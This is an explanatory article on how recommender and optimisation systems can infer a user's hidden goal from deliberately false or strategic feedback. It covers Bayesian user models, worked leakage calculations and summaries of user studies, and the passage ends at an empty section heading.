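# Inferring a user's hidden goal from strategic input: what deliberate steering reveals to a learning system

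## What does it mean for strategic input to reveal a goal?

Strategic input is feedback that a person gives to a learning system partly to influence what the system does next. Film services, search tools and design programs adapt to their users' ratings, clicks and answers, and their algorithms commonly treat each response as sincere. Users who notice that the system adapts can exploit this. Their responses may then be false but still be good evidence of what they want, provided the system has some model of why they gave them.

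*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a viewer who does not like *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* but clicks "like" because she wants more Tolkien-style fantasy films. A system that takes the click literally wrongly records that she enjoyed the film. It may then recommend fantasy films that please her, but the same record will also count in favour of the two *Hobbit* sequels. A system that models the reason for the click can instead infer that she wants fantasy, whatever she thought of this particular film. If she had honestly clicked "dislike", either system would probably have counted it as evidence against fantasy.

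Colella and colleagues remark in their closing discussion that strategic behaviour "can also leak information about the user's goal", which a system could use to help her further. They did not test this. In their experiment, people and an optimisation program searched together for the highest point of a curve. Steering sped up the search, but the program already had the same goal as the people, so there was no hidden goal to infer.

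For support they cite *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Brooks and Szafir (2019), which tested something slightly different. Participants moved an avatar across a grid to one of three goals, past a virtual robot, after the experimenters had explained how the robot moved. A program used the moves of 92 people to infer which of four robot behaviours each person had in mind. It was right in 45.2% of trials, against 25% by chance, so people's actions revealed something about how they expected the robot to behave. Brooks and Szafir also expected that accounting for these expectations would improve the program's estimate of the person's goal, but they found no significant gain. No one in the study gave false answers to change what the robot did.

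### The loop and its terms

A user can steer the system because its questions depend on earlier answers. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) describes the interaction as a loop. The system chooses a query, such as a film to ask about, then adds the user's answer to its data and updates its model, which determines the next query. Each answer therefore gives the system data about the current item and also affects the next query. A user who foresees the effect on the next query may prefer an answer other than the true one.

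The *hidden goal* is what the user wants from the interaction, which the system cannot observe directly. In the example, she wants more fantasy. A *faithful answer* reports the true value that the query asks for, such as how much she really likes *The Hobbit*. *Steering* means giving an answer that differs from the faithful one in order to change what the system does next. The definition includes this purpose because an accidental answer has no goal behind it to infer. Colella and colleagues count any departure from the true value as steering, which would include a slip of the mouse. A *strategic user* chooses input partly for its effect on the system's later behaviour. She need not steer every time, since the faithful answer is sometimes also the most useful one.

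Users can also steer by not clicking. In a stylised example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user enjoys some comedy videos that are untypical of her tastes, but doesn't click on them because she wants to shape what the platform recommends later. Researchers disagree about how common strategic behaviour is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) lists deliberately inaccurate answers to preference questions as one possible form, but adds that user strategic behaviour, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), a large behavioural study, reports that the preferences users reveal depend on their beliefs about the algorithm and on whether they look ahead, as well as on their true interests.

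A *naive learner* is a system that treats every answer as faithful. A *strategy-aware learner* interprets answers through a *user model*, an assumption about how a user with a given goal chooses input. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between that assumption and the user's actual behavior, and it can lead a learner to infer a purpose behind an answer that had none. Some of the original papers also use "naive user" or "naive teacher" for someone who answers faithfully.

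### From an answer to a goal

Suppose that a system holds a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the revised probability of a goal g after an answer a:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) · P(g) / P(a)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the user answers. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability that a user with that goal would give that answer. Dividing by P(a), the overall probability of the answer, makes the probabilities of the goals add up to one. A naive learner can also use Bayes' rule and differs only in its likelihood, which relates the answer to how much the user likes the film and leaves out her goal.

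The usual choice for the likelihood is the noisy-rational rule, which also goes by the names Boltzmann-rational and softmax:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β · Q(a, g))

Q(a, g) is the value of answer a to a user with goal g, including the value of what follows from it. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better answer. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the rule covers many kinds of human behaviour, from comparing two robot movements to switching a robot off, once the modeller specifies which options the person had and what each would have led to. In the film example, a "like" is evidence only because the viewer could have clicked something else. A naive learner connects the click to the film itself, while a strategy-aware learner connects it to the recommendations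 that will follow. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system that cannot observe the options may get them wrong, which makes its inferences worse.

For example, suppose a user has one of two goals, fantasy or crime drama, which are equally probable beforehand. Suppose also that "like" brings fantasy and "dislike" brings crime drama, that each user assigns the value 1 to the outcome she wants and 0 to the other, and that β = 2. A user who wants fantasy then clicks "like" with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a user who wants crime drama does so with probability 0.12. After a "like", the probability of the fantasy goal rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The calculation doesn't include the user's opinion of *The Hobbit*, so under this user model the click is evidence about her goal but not about the film. The same is true of the simplest planning user in the work of Peltola and colleagues, where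 the value of the current item drops out of the formula because the system has already chosen that item and no answer can change it.

Often a goal becomes clear only over a series of choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from behaviour that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identify a key difficulty called degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, fits any behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled how people infer the goals of figures moving through mazes, treating the inference as planning in reverse. They also call the problem ill-posed, and hold that solving it requires strong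 prior knowledge of what agents are likely to want. The viewer's click fits a wish for fantasy, for long adventure films or for other work by the same director. The system can distinguish these with further queries if it picks films that have one of the features and lack the others.

### Two kinds of system that users can steer

Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest point of an unknown function when each evaluation is expensive. In a recommender, the function could be the user's liking for every item in the catalogue. The system represents its uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, which supplies at every point x an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Neighbouring points are correlated, so an answer at one point also shifts the estimates around it. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the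 Bandit Setting*, analysed an upper-confidence-bound rule for choosing the next query:

next query = the x with the largest μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

The weight κ balances μ against σ. With μ alone, the search tends to get stuck on a minor peak, while with σ alone, it uses queries to reduce uncertainty in places where no peak is likely. Colella and colleagues, who describe the rule with the variance in place of the standard deviation, use it to illustrate steering. After a truthful answer to the third query, the algorithm's best estimate of the optimum lies near a minor peak. After an exaggerated answer to the same query, it starts to explore further left, where it has no observations and its uncertainty is high.

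A simpler problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler at a slot machine with several arms whose payouts are unknown. The gambler can exploit the arm that has paid best so far or explore the others. Thompson sampling draws one plausible success rate for each arm from the current probabilities and plays the arm with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The player has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling then plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never plays the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, but it keeps testing the third because there is little data about it.

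Suppose the arms are types of film and the successes are a user's clicks. One more click on the third type would raise its chance of selection from 0.18 to about 0.29, and one refusal would lower it to about 0.10. The first type already has a thousand trials, so one more click on it would change almost nothing. A single false answer therefore has the most effect where the system has the least data, and a user who understands this knows where to give false answers.

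### Leakage in bits

Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. Steering mixes the two, because the viewer clicks "like" on purpose to get a certain kind of recommendation but may never have thought about what the click reveals about her goal. An actor, by contrast, wants the audience to recognise the goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the same choice rule and Bayes' rule to design animations in which viewers will recognise, for example, that one character is helping another.

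*Goal leakage* is the information about the hidden goal that an observer can extract from the user's behaviour. Its measure for a single answer is the fall in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

leakage = H(goal before the answer) − H(goal after the answer), where H = −Σ P(g) · log₂ P(g)

Leakage is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally probable goals. In the calculation above, the "like" reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.53, so it leaks 0.47 bits. A more erratic user with β = 1 would leak 0.16 bits, a more consistent one with β = 4 would leak 0.87, and one who clicks at random would leak none.

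One answer can also leave an observer less certain. If the system starts at 90% for fantasy and the user clicks "dislike", the probability drops to about 55% and uncertainty rises by half a bit. But when the user model is correct, the average leakage over the possible answers cannot be negative, and in this case it is about 0.19 bits. That average is the mutual information between answer and goal, which Srinivas and colleagues call information gain when the unknown is a curve.

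These figures hold only if the learner has the right model of the user. A learner with the wrong model can become more certain as its beliefs shift towards the wrong goal, so a fall in entropy doesn't show that its inference is more accurate. If the viewer had clicked "dislike" only because she disliked *The Hobbit*, the strategy-aware learner in the example would have put the probability of crime drama at 0.88.

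### Information, extraction and benefit

An answer can carry information about the goal that a given system cannot extract. Neither the presence of that information nor the system's ability to extract it determines whether the user ends up better off.

An answer carries information about a user's goal only if users with different goals would tend to answer differently. Suppose the example included a third goal, more films by the same director, and that a user with this goal also gained by clicking "like". If the three goals are equally probable and users are perfectly consistent, the click rules out crime drama but doesn't distinguish between the other two goals. Uncertainty falls from 1.58 bits to 1, and no system can recover the remaining bit from that click, however good its user model is.

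How much a learner can infer about a user's goal from strategic input depends on its model of the user. A naive learner has no term for the goal in its likelihood, so it cannot infer why the viewer clicked, even when the same click would leave an observer with a better model nearly certain. A learner with a suitable model may still recover only part of the information in the input. The program that Brooks and Szafir tested had the correct list of four robot behaviours to choose from, but it picked the wrong one in more than half of the trials.

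Steering can benefit a user even when the system doesn't infer her goal. The optimiser in the experiment by Colella and colleagues took every answer at face value, and people still sped it up. In the comedy example of *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, both the user and the platform do better when she is strategic. Correct inference does not guarantee that she benefits, because a company that has worked out what she wants may use that knowledge to raise the price. In the game-theoretic model of *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user's ability to steer the algorithm towards the items she prefers also depends on the strategies of the platform's other users.

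## Do people steer learning systems on purpose, and does it help them?

People steer a learning system when they can see how it responds to them, and in the experiment by Colella and colleagues, steering helped. Each trial began with a randomly generated curve, which the participant could see in full on her screen. The program, a Bayesian optimiser using the upper-confidence-bound rule, had to find the curve's highest point without access to the curve. It picked a point on the horizontal axis, and she was asked how high the curve was there. She could set a slider to any height she liked, and the program used her answer to choose its next point. The screen also showed the program's current estimate of the curve, with a shaded band for its uncertainty, and updated both after every answer.

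The score, from 0 to 100, was the highest point the program had queried so far on the true curve. An exaggerated answer could therefore raise the score only by leading the program to query higher points later.

The 21 participants each did ten trials of ten queries and then twenty trials of five queries, with five practice trials before each session. As a baseline, the researchers ran standard Bayesian optimisation on the same curves from the same starting points, averaging 25 runs for each trial. The baseline represents a user who always answers faithfully.

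### How an exaggerated answer moves the search

In the example by Colella and colleagues, an inflated third answer sends the program left, when a truthful one would have kept it near a minor peak. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that κ = 1 and that, after the truthful answer, the estimate μ near that peak is 60 and the uncertainty σ is 5, so the total μ + κσ is 65. Further left, where the program has not yet asked anything, μ is 30 and σ is 20, so the total is 50. The program stays near the minor peak because the total is higher there.

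Suppose instead that the participant overstates the height of a point at the edge of the unexplored region. Because neighbouring points are correlated, the estimate further left also rises, say from 30 to 50. The total there becomes 70, and the program goes left. The uncertainty has not changed, because in a Gaussian process with fixed settings σ depends on which points the program has queried, not on the answers. A false answer therefore affects the program's choice only by changing the estimate, and the estimate needs to rise least where the uncertainty is already high.

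But the false answer stays in the program's data. If it is far too high, the program may keep querying around a peak that does not exist. This could explain why participants who steered moderately seem to have done best, although Colella and colleagues say only that their graph suggests this result. Participants also chose how much to steer, so those who steered moderately may have differed in other ways from those who steered a lot.

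### What the experiment found

The program reached higher scores than the baseline when people answered its queries (t(599) = 4.1, p < 0.001), and its scores rose faster with each query (t(596) = 2.2, p = 0.031). The program, the curves and the starting points were the same in both cases, so the advantage must have come from the answers. Someone who reported every height accurately would have done about as well as the baseline.

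Colella and colleagues also expected people who knew about Bayesian optimisation to do better than people who did not. Overall they did not (t(51) = −0.4), but the effect of knowledge varied with the number of queries (t(289) = 2.0, p = 0.042). The researchers suggest that both groups reach similar scores, but the knowledgeable group needs fewer queries. This is weak evidence, because the groups had only nine and twelve people and the p-value is close to 0.05.

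The average answer was off by 19.7 on a scale where 0 is the true height and 100 is the largest departure the screen allowed. The standard deviation was 26.13, with a long upper tail. Colella and colleagues write that most answers were far from the true values, but these figures fit better with many small departures and some very large ones. Their definition of steering, given on their project page, is stricter than this measure. It requires that the user has learned a model of the system and gives untruthful feedback as part of a strategy for reaching the goal sooner. The experiment measured how untruthful the answers were, but the strategy is inferred from the better scores. That inference is reasonable, because careless errors would hardly speed up the search on average. Two participants did worse than the baseline. One reported not understanding the task, and the other had given random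 answers in some sessions to see how the system behaved.

The same benefit may not appear elsewhere. Eighteen of the 21 participants had a background in computer science, technology or engineering, and 16 had at least a master's degree. They could also see the program's estimate and its uncertainty, which no film service shows its customers. In a small pilot without this display, people were much less able to steer.

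The participants also knew from the start where the peak was, and they could convey this only by giving one height per query. If they had been able to click on the peak, they would have had no reason to exaggerate. A viewer who knows she wants fantasy but has only "like" and "dislike" buttons is in a similar position, except that she does not know which film in the catalogue she would enjoy most. The experiment also had no hidden goal for the program to infer. Peltola and colleagues came closer to testing such inference in a word-search study with users.

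### Strategic behaviour in a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* tested whether people adapt to an algorithm even when they can't see how it works. The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player chose songs at random regardless of what they did, so any difference between groups had to come from participants' beliefs, not the songs they heard.

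The researchers varied what participants believed about the study's purpose and about how the algorithm learned. Half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new. A user who reacts only to the song that is playing should behave the same way in all six combinations.

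Participants who had read that likes and dislikes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had read that listening time counted. The abstract gives this as 1.9 times as many, though the averages give a ratio of about 1.8. The gap combines an increase in one group with a decrease in the other. Compared with people who learned nothing new, the first group gave 2.9 more ratings and the second gave 3.0 fewer (p < 0.001 for both).

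The promise of recommendations had an effect of about the same size. Participants who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes (p < 0.001), skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds (p = 0.009) and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls (p = 0.04). They also spent less time on each song. The researchers interpret this as people going through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, even though it meant spending less time listening to music they enjoyed. The effect on ratings was larger among people who used music services more than once a week (4.7 more ratings, against 1.5 for the others, p = 0.03 for the difference), which makes sense if they had more to gain from good recommendations.

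Participants may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted, a problem known as experimenter demand. If a researcher says that likes count, people may press "like" to be obliging. The researchers reply that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose and had no reason to guess that it would affect her clicks. They also point to changes in behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, such as the drop in likes among people who had read about listening time, and argue that younger and older participants responded differently although the instructions did not depend on age.

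The first argument is the most convincing. The drop in likes could still be obedience, since someone who hears that listening time counts may conclude that her likes matter little to the experimenter. According to the discussion, people who had read about likes significantly changed how much their listening time varied, but in the results section this effect has p = 0.06 and is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only clear age difference was in fast skips.

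The main difficulty in applying these results to steering is that the experiment counted likes without recording whether participants liked the songs. Someone who rates more songs because ratings count is acting strategically, even if every rating is honest. Honest ratings of this kind also help a naive learner, because they give it more accurate data. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people take the algorithm into account, but little evidence about how often they give it false answers.

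Some participants certainly steered the algorithm on purpose. One gave a Blink-182 song a thumbs-up in the hope of pushing it towards rock, but wrote of the band in the survey afterwards, "I'm not really crazy about them". Another hated the Blink-182 song they heard but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and punk in general. These are real cases of the *Hobbit* example. A system would still have to work out the reason for each false "like", because only the second participant wanted to hear more of the band.

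### How many people say that they do it

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023), a mainly game-theoretic paper, includes one of several surveys that have asked people about their own behaviour. Around 60% of the 100 American TikTok users surveyed in December 2022 and January 2023 said they did something to curate their feeds. Common methods included watching videos of a kind they wanted to see more of (21%) and giving explicit feedback such as likes and follows (17%).

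Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, asked similar questions of 100 American users of social media, streaming and music services in May 2025. Of these, 68 had at some point interacted with content in order to affect their own recommendations, and 62 had avoided interacting for the same reason. In the music-player study, about 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on the services they normally use, 28% described none, and the rest gave unclear answers.

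These figures are rough. With 100 respondents, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, and all three groups came from websites that pay people to do online tasks, so they may know more about algorithms than most users. The researchers got the 47% by having ChatGPT sort free-text answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question was also leading, because it asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it and then gave examples of both.

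More importantly, the survey questions were about influencing the system, not about giving it false signals. Someone who likes a cooking video because she enjoyed it and wants more would count toward both the 60% and the 68%, and so would someone who likes one that bored her, but only the second is steering. The share of users who have ever steered must therefore be smaller than these percentages, and the surveys do not show by how much.

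Surveys also don't show how much of the data steering affects, since a person who has done it once counts the same as a person who does it every day. This may partly explain why *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* describes strategic behaviour by users as probably limited, while most people surveyed say they have tried it. To interpret clicks, a platform needs to know what share of them are strategic, which a survey of people cannot measure.

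Users also sometimes act to influence what other people see. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 people had interacted with content or avoided it for this reason. Most of those who interacted wanted to promote particular creators or sources. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a stranger's fundraising video so that it would reach more people. A strategy-aware learner that considers only goals for the user's own feed would conclude that this person wants more fundraising videos, and a naive learner would make much the same mistake.

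### Users act on their own theories

The meaning of a strategic answer depends on what the user believes about the system, and most users have to guess. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents which of several videos they would watch to make TikTok show them more sport. Neither scenario offered a sports video, and majorities chose beard-cutting in one and weight loss in the other. To see less make-up content, most chose American football in one scenario and weightlifting in another. More than half explained their choices by the gender they associated with the content, and about a fifth relied on other stereotypes.

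To interpret a user's click on a beard-cutting video as a request for sport, a system would need a user model that includes her belief that the system links the two. Whether the system actually links them affects only whether her attempt succeeds. The model therefore has to describe her idea of the algorithm, which may be quite different from the algorithm itself. In the experiment by Colella and colleagues, the screen showed the program's estimate, so the participants had much less to guess.

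Interviews give a better idea of how people steer these systems. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, between December 2022 and April 2023. Recommender research usually distinguishes explicit feedback, such as a rating, from implicit feedback, such as a view or click recorded in passing. Li and colleagues add "intentional implicit feedback", ordinary actions that users take partly so that the system will notice them. Twenty interviewees deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 ran searches to change their feeds, 14 clicked on posts for the same reason, and 12 stopped using an app or switched to another. One person talked loudly about certain topics, hoping the app was listening.

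Much of this is faithful too, since swiping past a boring video expresses boredom. But 18 of the 34 wanted a more varied feed, which gives people a reason to choose things that don't match their tastes. Some searched for subjects they had shown no interest in before, to get away from what the algorithm kept showing them. A naive learner would record a new interest in each subject. It could detect the wish for variety only by looking at several searches together.

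### Does it work on real platforms?

There is much less evidence on whether steering helps people than on whether they try it. The music-player experiment could not test whether it helps because the songs were random, and its researchers leave the question to future work. The surveys recorded what people did but not whether it helped them.

Li and colleagues' interviewees had mixed results when they tried to steer their feeds. Many noticed obvious changes after a search. Others had to mark posts as "Not interested" several times before similar ones became rarer, and one woman had to do so repeatedly to undo the effect of watching one long video to the end. Another interviewee had often searched for the volleyball anime *Haikyuu!!*, and her feed stayed full of it even after she moved on to a different series and searched for that. A third looked up examination centres and received posts about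 good-luck rituals, which she did not believe in and which made her anxious.

The *Haikyuu!!* case fits the bandit example in the previous section, which implies that the longer a user's history is, the harder it is for her to steer away from it. This is only an interpretation, since nobody outside the platform knows which algorithm produced the feed in this case. Personal reports are also poor evidence of cause and effect, because feeds change often, for many reasons, and a user who has just tried to change hers is likely to credit her own efforts.

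*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides better evidence, from a large randomised field experiment, that behaviour not driven by taste can alter a live recommender. A platform ran a temporary campaign as part of a content-moderation effort, and the campaign changed what users did. The recommender learned from this changed behaviour and moved their feeds towards different categories of content, which led to a lasting rise in engagement. The platform had not intended this result, and the users were not trying to steer the recommender, so the experiment does not show that users can steer recommendations towards what they want.

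All these studies concern feeds, music players or an optimisation task, and their results may not apply to chat assistants, where a user can often just say what she wants.

### Steering towards something and hiding a taste

People also give misleading answers to hide a taste from the system. Respondents in Haupt and colleagues' study described both kinds of behaviour. One liked animal videos and comedy without enjoying them, to get away from darker content for a while. Although the individual likes were false, they were meant to tell the system what the person wanted to see. Another respondent hid an interest in hiking by following no hikers, and wrote that TikTok "doesn't know i have an interest in it".

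People may hide what they watch for different reasons. When Haupt and colleagues asked what people would do if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, around 30% said they would watch other things. Ten respondents would watch content they currently avoid, for example because it is embarrassing. Nine would watch things they like but do not want filling their feeds, and another nine would explore more.

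For the second group, the hidden goal is still about recommendations. These users enjoy a kind of video but want to see little of it, and a system that detected this could help by recommending it less often. A person who is embarrassed by her own taste may not want the system to detect it at all, so a correct inference would defeat her purpose. Only two of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had taken steps to protect their privacy, compared with 23 who wanted more relevant recommendations. Both had turned personalisation off, but eventually turned it back on after finding the feed much less relevant and engaging without it.

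These motives are hard to distinguish from the data, because a user leaves the same record whether she skips a video out of boredom, to keep her feed varied or out of embarrassment. A missing click is harder to interpret than a false "like", which is at least a recorded event, because users leave almost everything in the catalogue unclicked.

A few people try to prevent inference altogether. One participant in the music-player study clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they liked, subscribed to dozens of channels, and sometimes left the room with something playing, to be "purposefully unpredictable". They did this to get a steady supply of new material, and went to their subscriptions for what they really wanted to watch. A strategy-aware learner that treated each of those likes as a request for similar videos would do no better than a naive one, and would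 learn more from what this person played from the subscription list.

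## How can a system work out the goal from a strategic answer?

To infer a goal from a strategic answer, a system needs to predict what a user with each possible goal would have answered. Peltola and colleagues do this by treating the user as a planner. Their method works out which answer would best serve a given goal, assuming that the user knows how the system picks its questions. The system can then raise the probability of the goals that the user's actual answer would have served.

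The main example is a word search. The user has a target word in mind, and the system shows her words one at a time and asks whether each is relevant. The words are the arms of a multi-armed bandit, and the system picks the next one by Thompson sampling. A list of numbers represents the meaning of each word, and the hidden goal is a matching list of weights, θ. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the word's relevance to the user. The more relevant the word, the more likely a faithful user is to say "yes".

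The same weights determine how relevant the user finds each word and which words she wants the system to ask about. Faithful answers therefore also carry some information about the goal, and a naive learner can eventually infer the goal from them. A strategy-aware learner should infer it sooner if the user is planning her answers.

### How the user plans

A naive learner follows a fixed procedure after each answer. It updates its probabilities for the weights, then draws the next word. A user who knows this procedure can calculate how likely each word is to come next after a "yes" and after a "no". Peltola and colleagues describe her task as a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing a series of actions when each one affects what happens later. Her actions are her answers, and the learner's procedure determines which question follows. Her reward at each step is the relevance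 of the word she is asked about, so she tries to steer the learner to relevant words quickly.

A user's best plan can include a false answer. In one of their examples, ten items lie along a line, with one peak of relevance on the left and a higher one on the right. The system first asks about the sixth item, which is in the dip between the peaks. A faithful user would say "yes" to it with probability 0.06. A user who plans one step ahead says "yes" because that makes the system more likely to ask next about an item near the higher peak.

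### Turning the plan into a likelihood

People do not plan perfectly, so Peltola and colleagues use the noisy-rational rule from the first section, in which β sets how reliably the user picks the better answer. The value of an answer is the total relevance the user can expect if she gives it and plans optimally afterwards.

The formula is simplest for a user who looks only one step ahead. For her, the value of "yes" is c + V(yes), where c is the relevance of the current word and V(yes) is the expected relevance of the next word if she says "yes". The value of "no" is c + V(no). The rule gives:

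P(yes | θ) = exp(β(c + V(yes))) / [exp(β(c + V(yes))) + exp(β(c + V(no)))]

The factor exp(βc) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves:

P(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(yes) − V(no))))

The relevance of the current word makes no difference to the comparison between the two answers, because neither can change a question already asked. It does matter if the system may ask about the same word again, since that word is then also one of the possible next words.

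V(yes) is the average relevance of the next word under θ, weighted by each word's probability of coming next after a "yes". A "yes" therefore expresses a preference for one mixture of next words over another, and its meaning depends on the history. Early in the search, a "yes" to a word may bring up a new group of words and reveal a lot about the goal. Later, the system's estimate may be so firm that the same next words are likely after either answer. V(yes) and V(no) are then almost equal, and the answer reveals almost nothing about a planning user's goal, however strongly she feels about the word itself.

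The probabilities of the next words come from a simulated naive learner, because Peltola and colleagues assume that the user plans with such a learner in mind. The real system is no longer naive, so her picture of it is wrong, but the system has a model of that picture and can correct for the error. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on choosing data to teach a learning algorithm, describes this kind of correction. A learner that runs one algorithm can reinterpret lessons meant for another, provided it has information about which algorithm the teacher had in mind.

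If users discovered that the system had changed, they might plan differently, and its interpretation of their answers would be out of date. The system could allow for that too, and users could then adapt again, without end. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, number these layers of reasoning. A user who answers literally is at level 1, a system that picks questions for her is at level 2, a user who plans against that system, like the one in the word search, is at level 3, and a system that allows for her planning is at level 4.

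### An example with two options

Suppose a system can ask about only two items, A and B, and the user wants it to concentrate on one of them. Both goals are equally likely. The item she wants has relevance 1 and the other has relevance 0. The system asks about A. If she says "yes", it will ask about A again with probability 0.7, and if she says "no", with probability 0.3. Otherwise it will ask about B.

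A user who wants A expects 0.7 from "yes" and 0.3 from "no", a difference of 0.4 in favour of "yes". For a user who wants B, the difference is 0.4 in favour of "no". After a "yes", the odds that the user wants A are therefore exp(0.4β) to 1. For comparison, suppose a faithful user says "yes" to A with probability 0.7 if she wants A and 0.3 if she does not.

| User | Odds for A after one "yes" | Leakage |
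|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.3 to 1 | 0.12 bits |
| Planning, β = 2 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.11 bits |
| Planning, β = 5 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.47 bits |
| Planning, β = 10 | 55 to 1 | 0.87 bits |
| Planning, β = 20 | about 2,980 to 1 | 0.996 bits |

A single answer from a very reliable planner identifies the goal almost with certainty. To reach the same odds with a faithful user, the system would need ten more answers in favour of A than against it, which would take 25 questions on average. But strategic answers are more informative than faithful ones only if the user plans reliably enough, with a β above about 2.1. Below that, the user's answers reveal slightly less than a faithful user's would.

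The leakage depends on β multiplied by the difference that the answer makes. The film example in the first section leaked 0.47 bits at β = 2 because the answer decided the next recommendation with certainty. Here the answer only shifts the probabilities, so the same leakage requires a β of 5. A system therefore cannot distinguish a careful user who hardly minds which item comes next from a careless one who minds a lot, unless it learns β in some other way.

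Reliability also has a drawback. A perfect planner gives the same answers whether she prefers A to B slightly or strongly, so her answers reveal the order of her preferences but not their strength. A less reliable user makes more mistakes when she has little at stake, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how much she cares. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a moderator who recommends actions to several agents and observes whether they comply. The moderator can learn the agents' preferences completely, apart from the zero point and unit of the scale, if they respond noisily, but a larger set of possible preferences remains if they always choose what is best for them.

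### When the user may be faithful after all

The two-option example also shows the danger of assuming that the user is a planner. A faithful user who wants A will still say "no" to it 30% of the time. A learner that models the user as a planner with β = 20 would then give odds of about 2,980 to 1 in favour of B. A naive learner would also favour B, but only at 2.3 to 1, and the next few answers would probably correct the error.

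Peltola and colleagues therefore tested a learner that allows for both kinds of answer:

P(answer | θ, w) = (1 − w) · P(answer if faithful) + w · P(answer if planned)

The weight w is the share of planned answers. The learner starts by treating every value of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and estimates w along with the goal. The formula mixes the two likelihoods separately for each answer, so it also covers a user who steers some of the time and otherwise answers faithfully.

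In the two-option example with β = 20, one "yes" gives this mixture learner odds of 5.7 to 1, or 0.39 bits. It could have learned much more from a reliable planner, but a misleading answer also does much less damage. The learner then adjusts w based on how consistent the answers are. Suppose it asks about A twice and the effect on the next question is the same each time. Two matching answers raise its average estimate of w from 0.5 to 0.55, while a "yes" and a "no" lower it to 0.35, since a reliable planner would hardly ever contradict herself.

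### Simulated users

Peltola and colleagues ran 100 simulated searches for each pairing of user and learner. Each search used 100 words drawn at random from a set of 10,000. One of the 100 was the target, and the search lasted 30 questions. The planning users looked one step ahead with β = 20. The researchers measured the total relevance of the words the system asked about and how often the learner correctly ranked a random pair of words by relevance.

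| Simulated user | Naive learner | Learner that expects planning | Mixture learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Baseline | Much worse than the baseline | About the same as the baseline |
| Planning | Much better than the baseline | Better still | About as good as the learner that expects planning |

A planning user did better than a faithful one even with a naive learner, which fits Colella and colleagues' finding that people can speed up a search by steering. The same kind of user did better still with a learner that models planning, because that learner interpreted the user's answers correctly. It also ranked the words better by the end, so it had learned more about the goal rather than just asking luckier questions.

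Planning was so useful partly because of the task. In Peltola and colleagues' settings, a faithful user says "yes" to the target word about 98% of the time and to an unrelated word about 2% of the time. Most early answers are therefore "no", which gives the learner little guidance. A planning user can say "yes" to a word that only leads toward the target. When the researchers changed the settings so that more words were relevant, steering a naive learner helped less, but a planning user with a strategy-aware learner still had a considerable advantage. The conclusions were similar with 500 words, and with data on wines and plant leaves instead of words.

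The benefit in these simulations is probably close to the best case, because the simulated planners followed exactly the rule that the learner assumed, and the learner had the correct β. Performance fell markedly when the researchers made the users much less reliable planners, even though they gave the learner the new β. The learner's model was still correct in that test, so the loss came from the users' weaker planning, as in the two-option example.

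A β of 20 describes a very careful user in this task. The relevance of a word can range from −12 to 4, and such a user picks the better answer 88% of the time even when the two answers differ by 0.1 in the expected relevance of the next word. Few people could judge the consequences of an answer so precisely, particularly if they have never seen how the system works.

### The study with people

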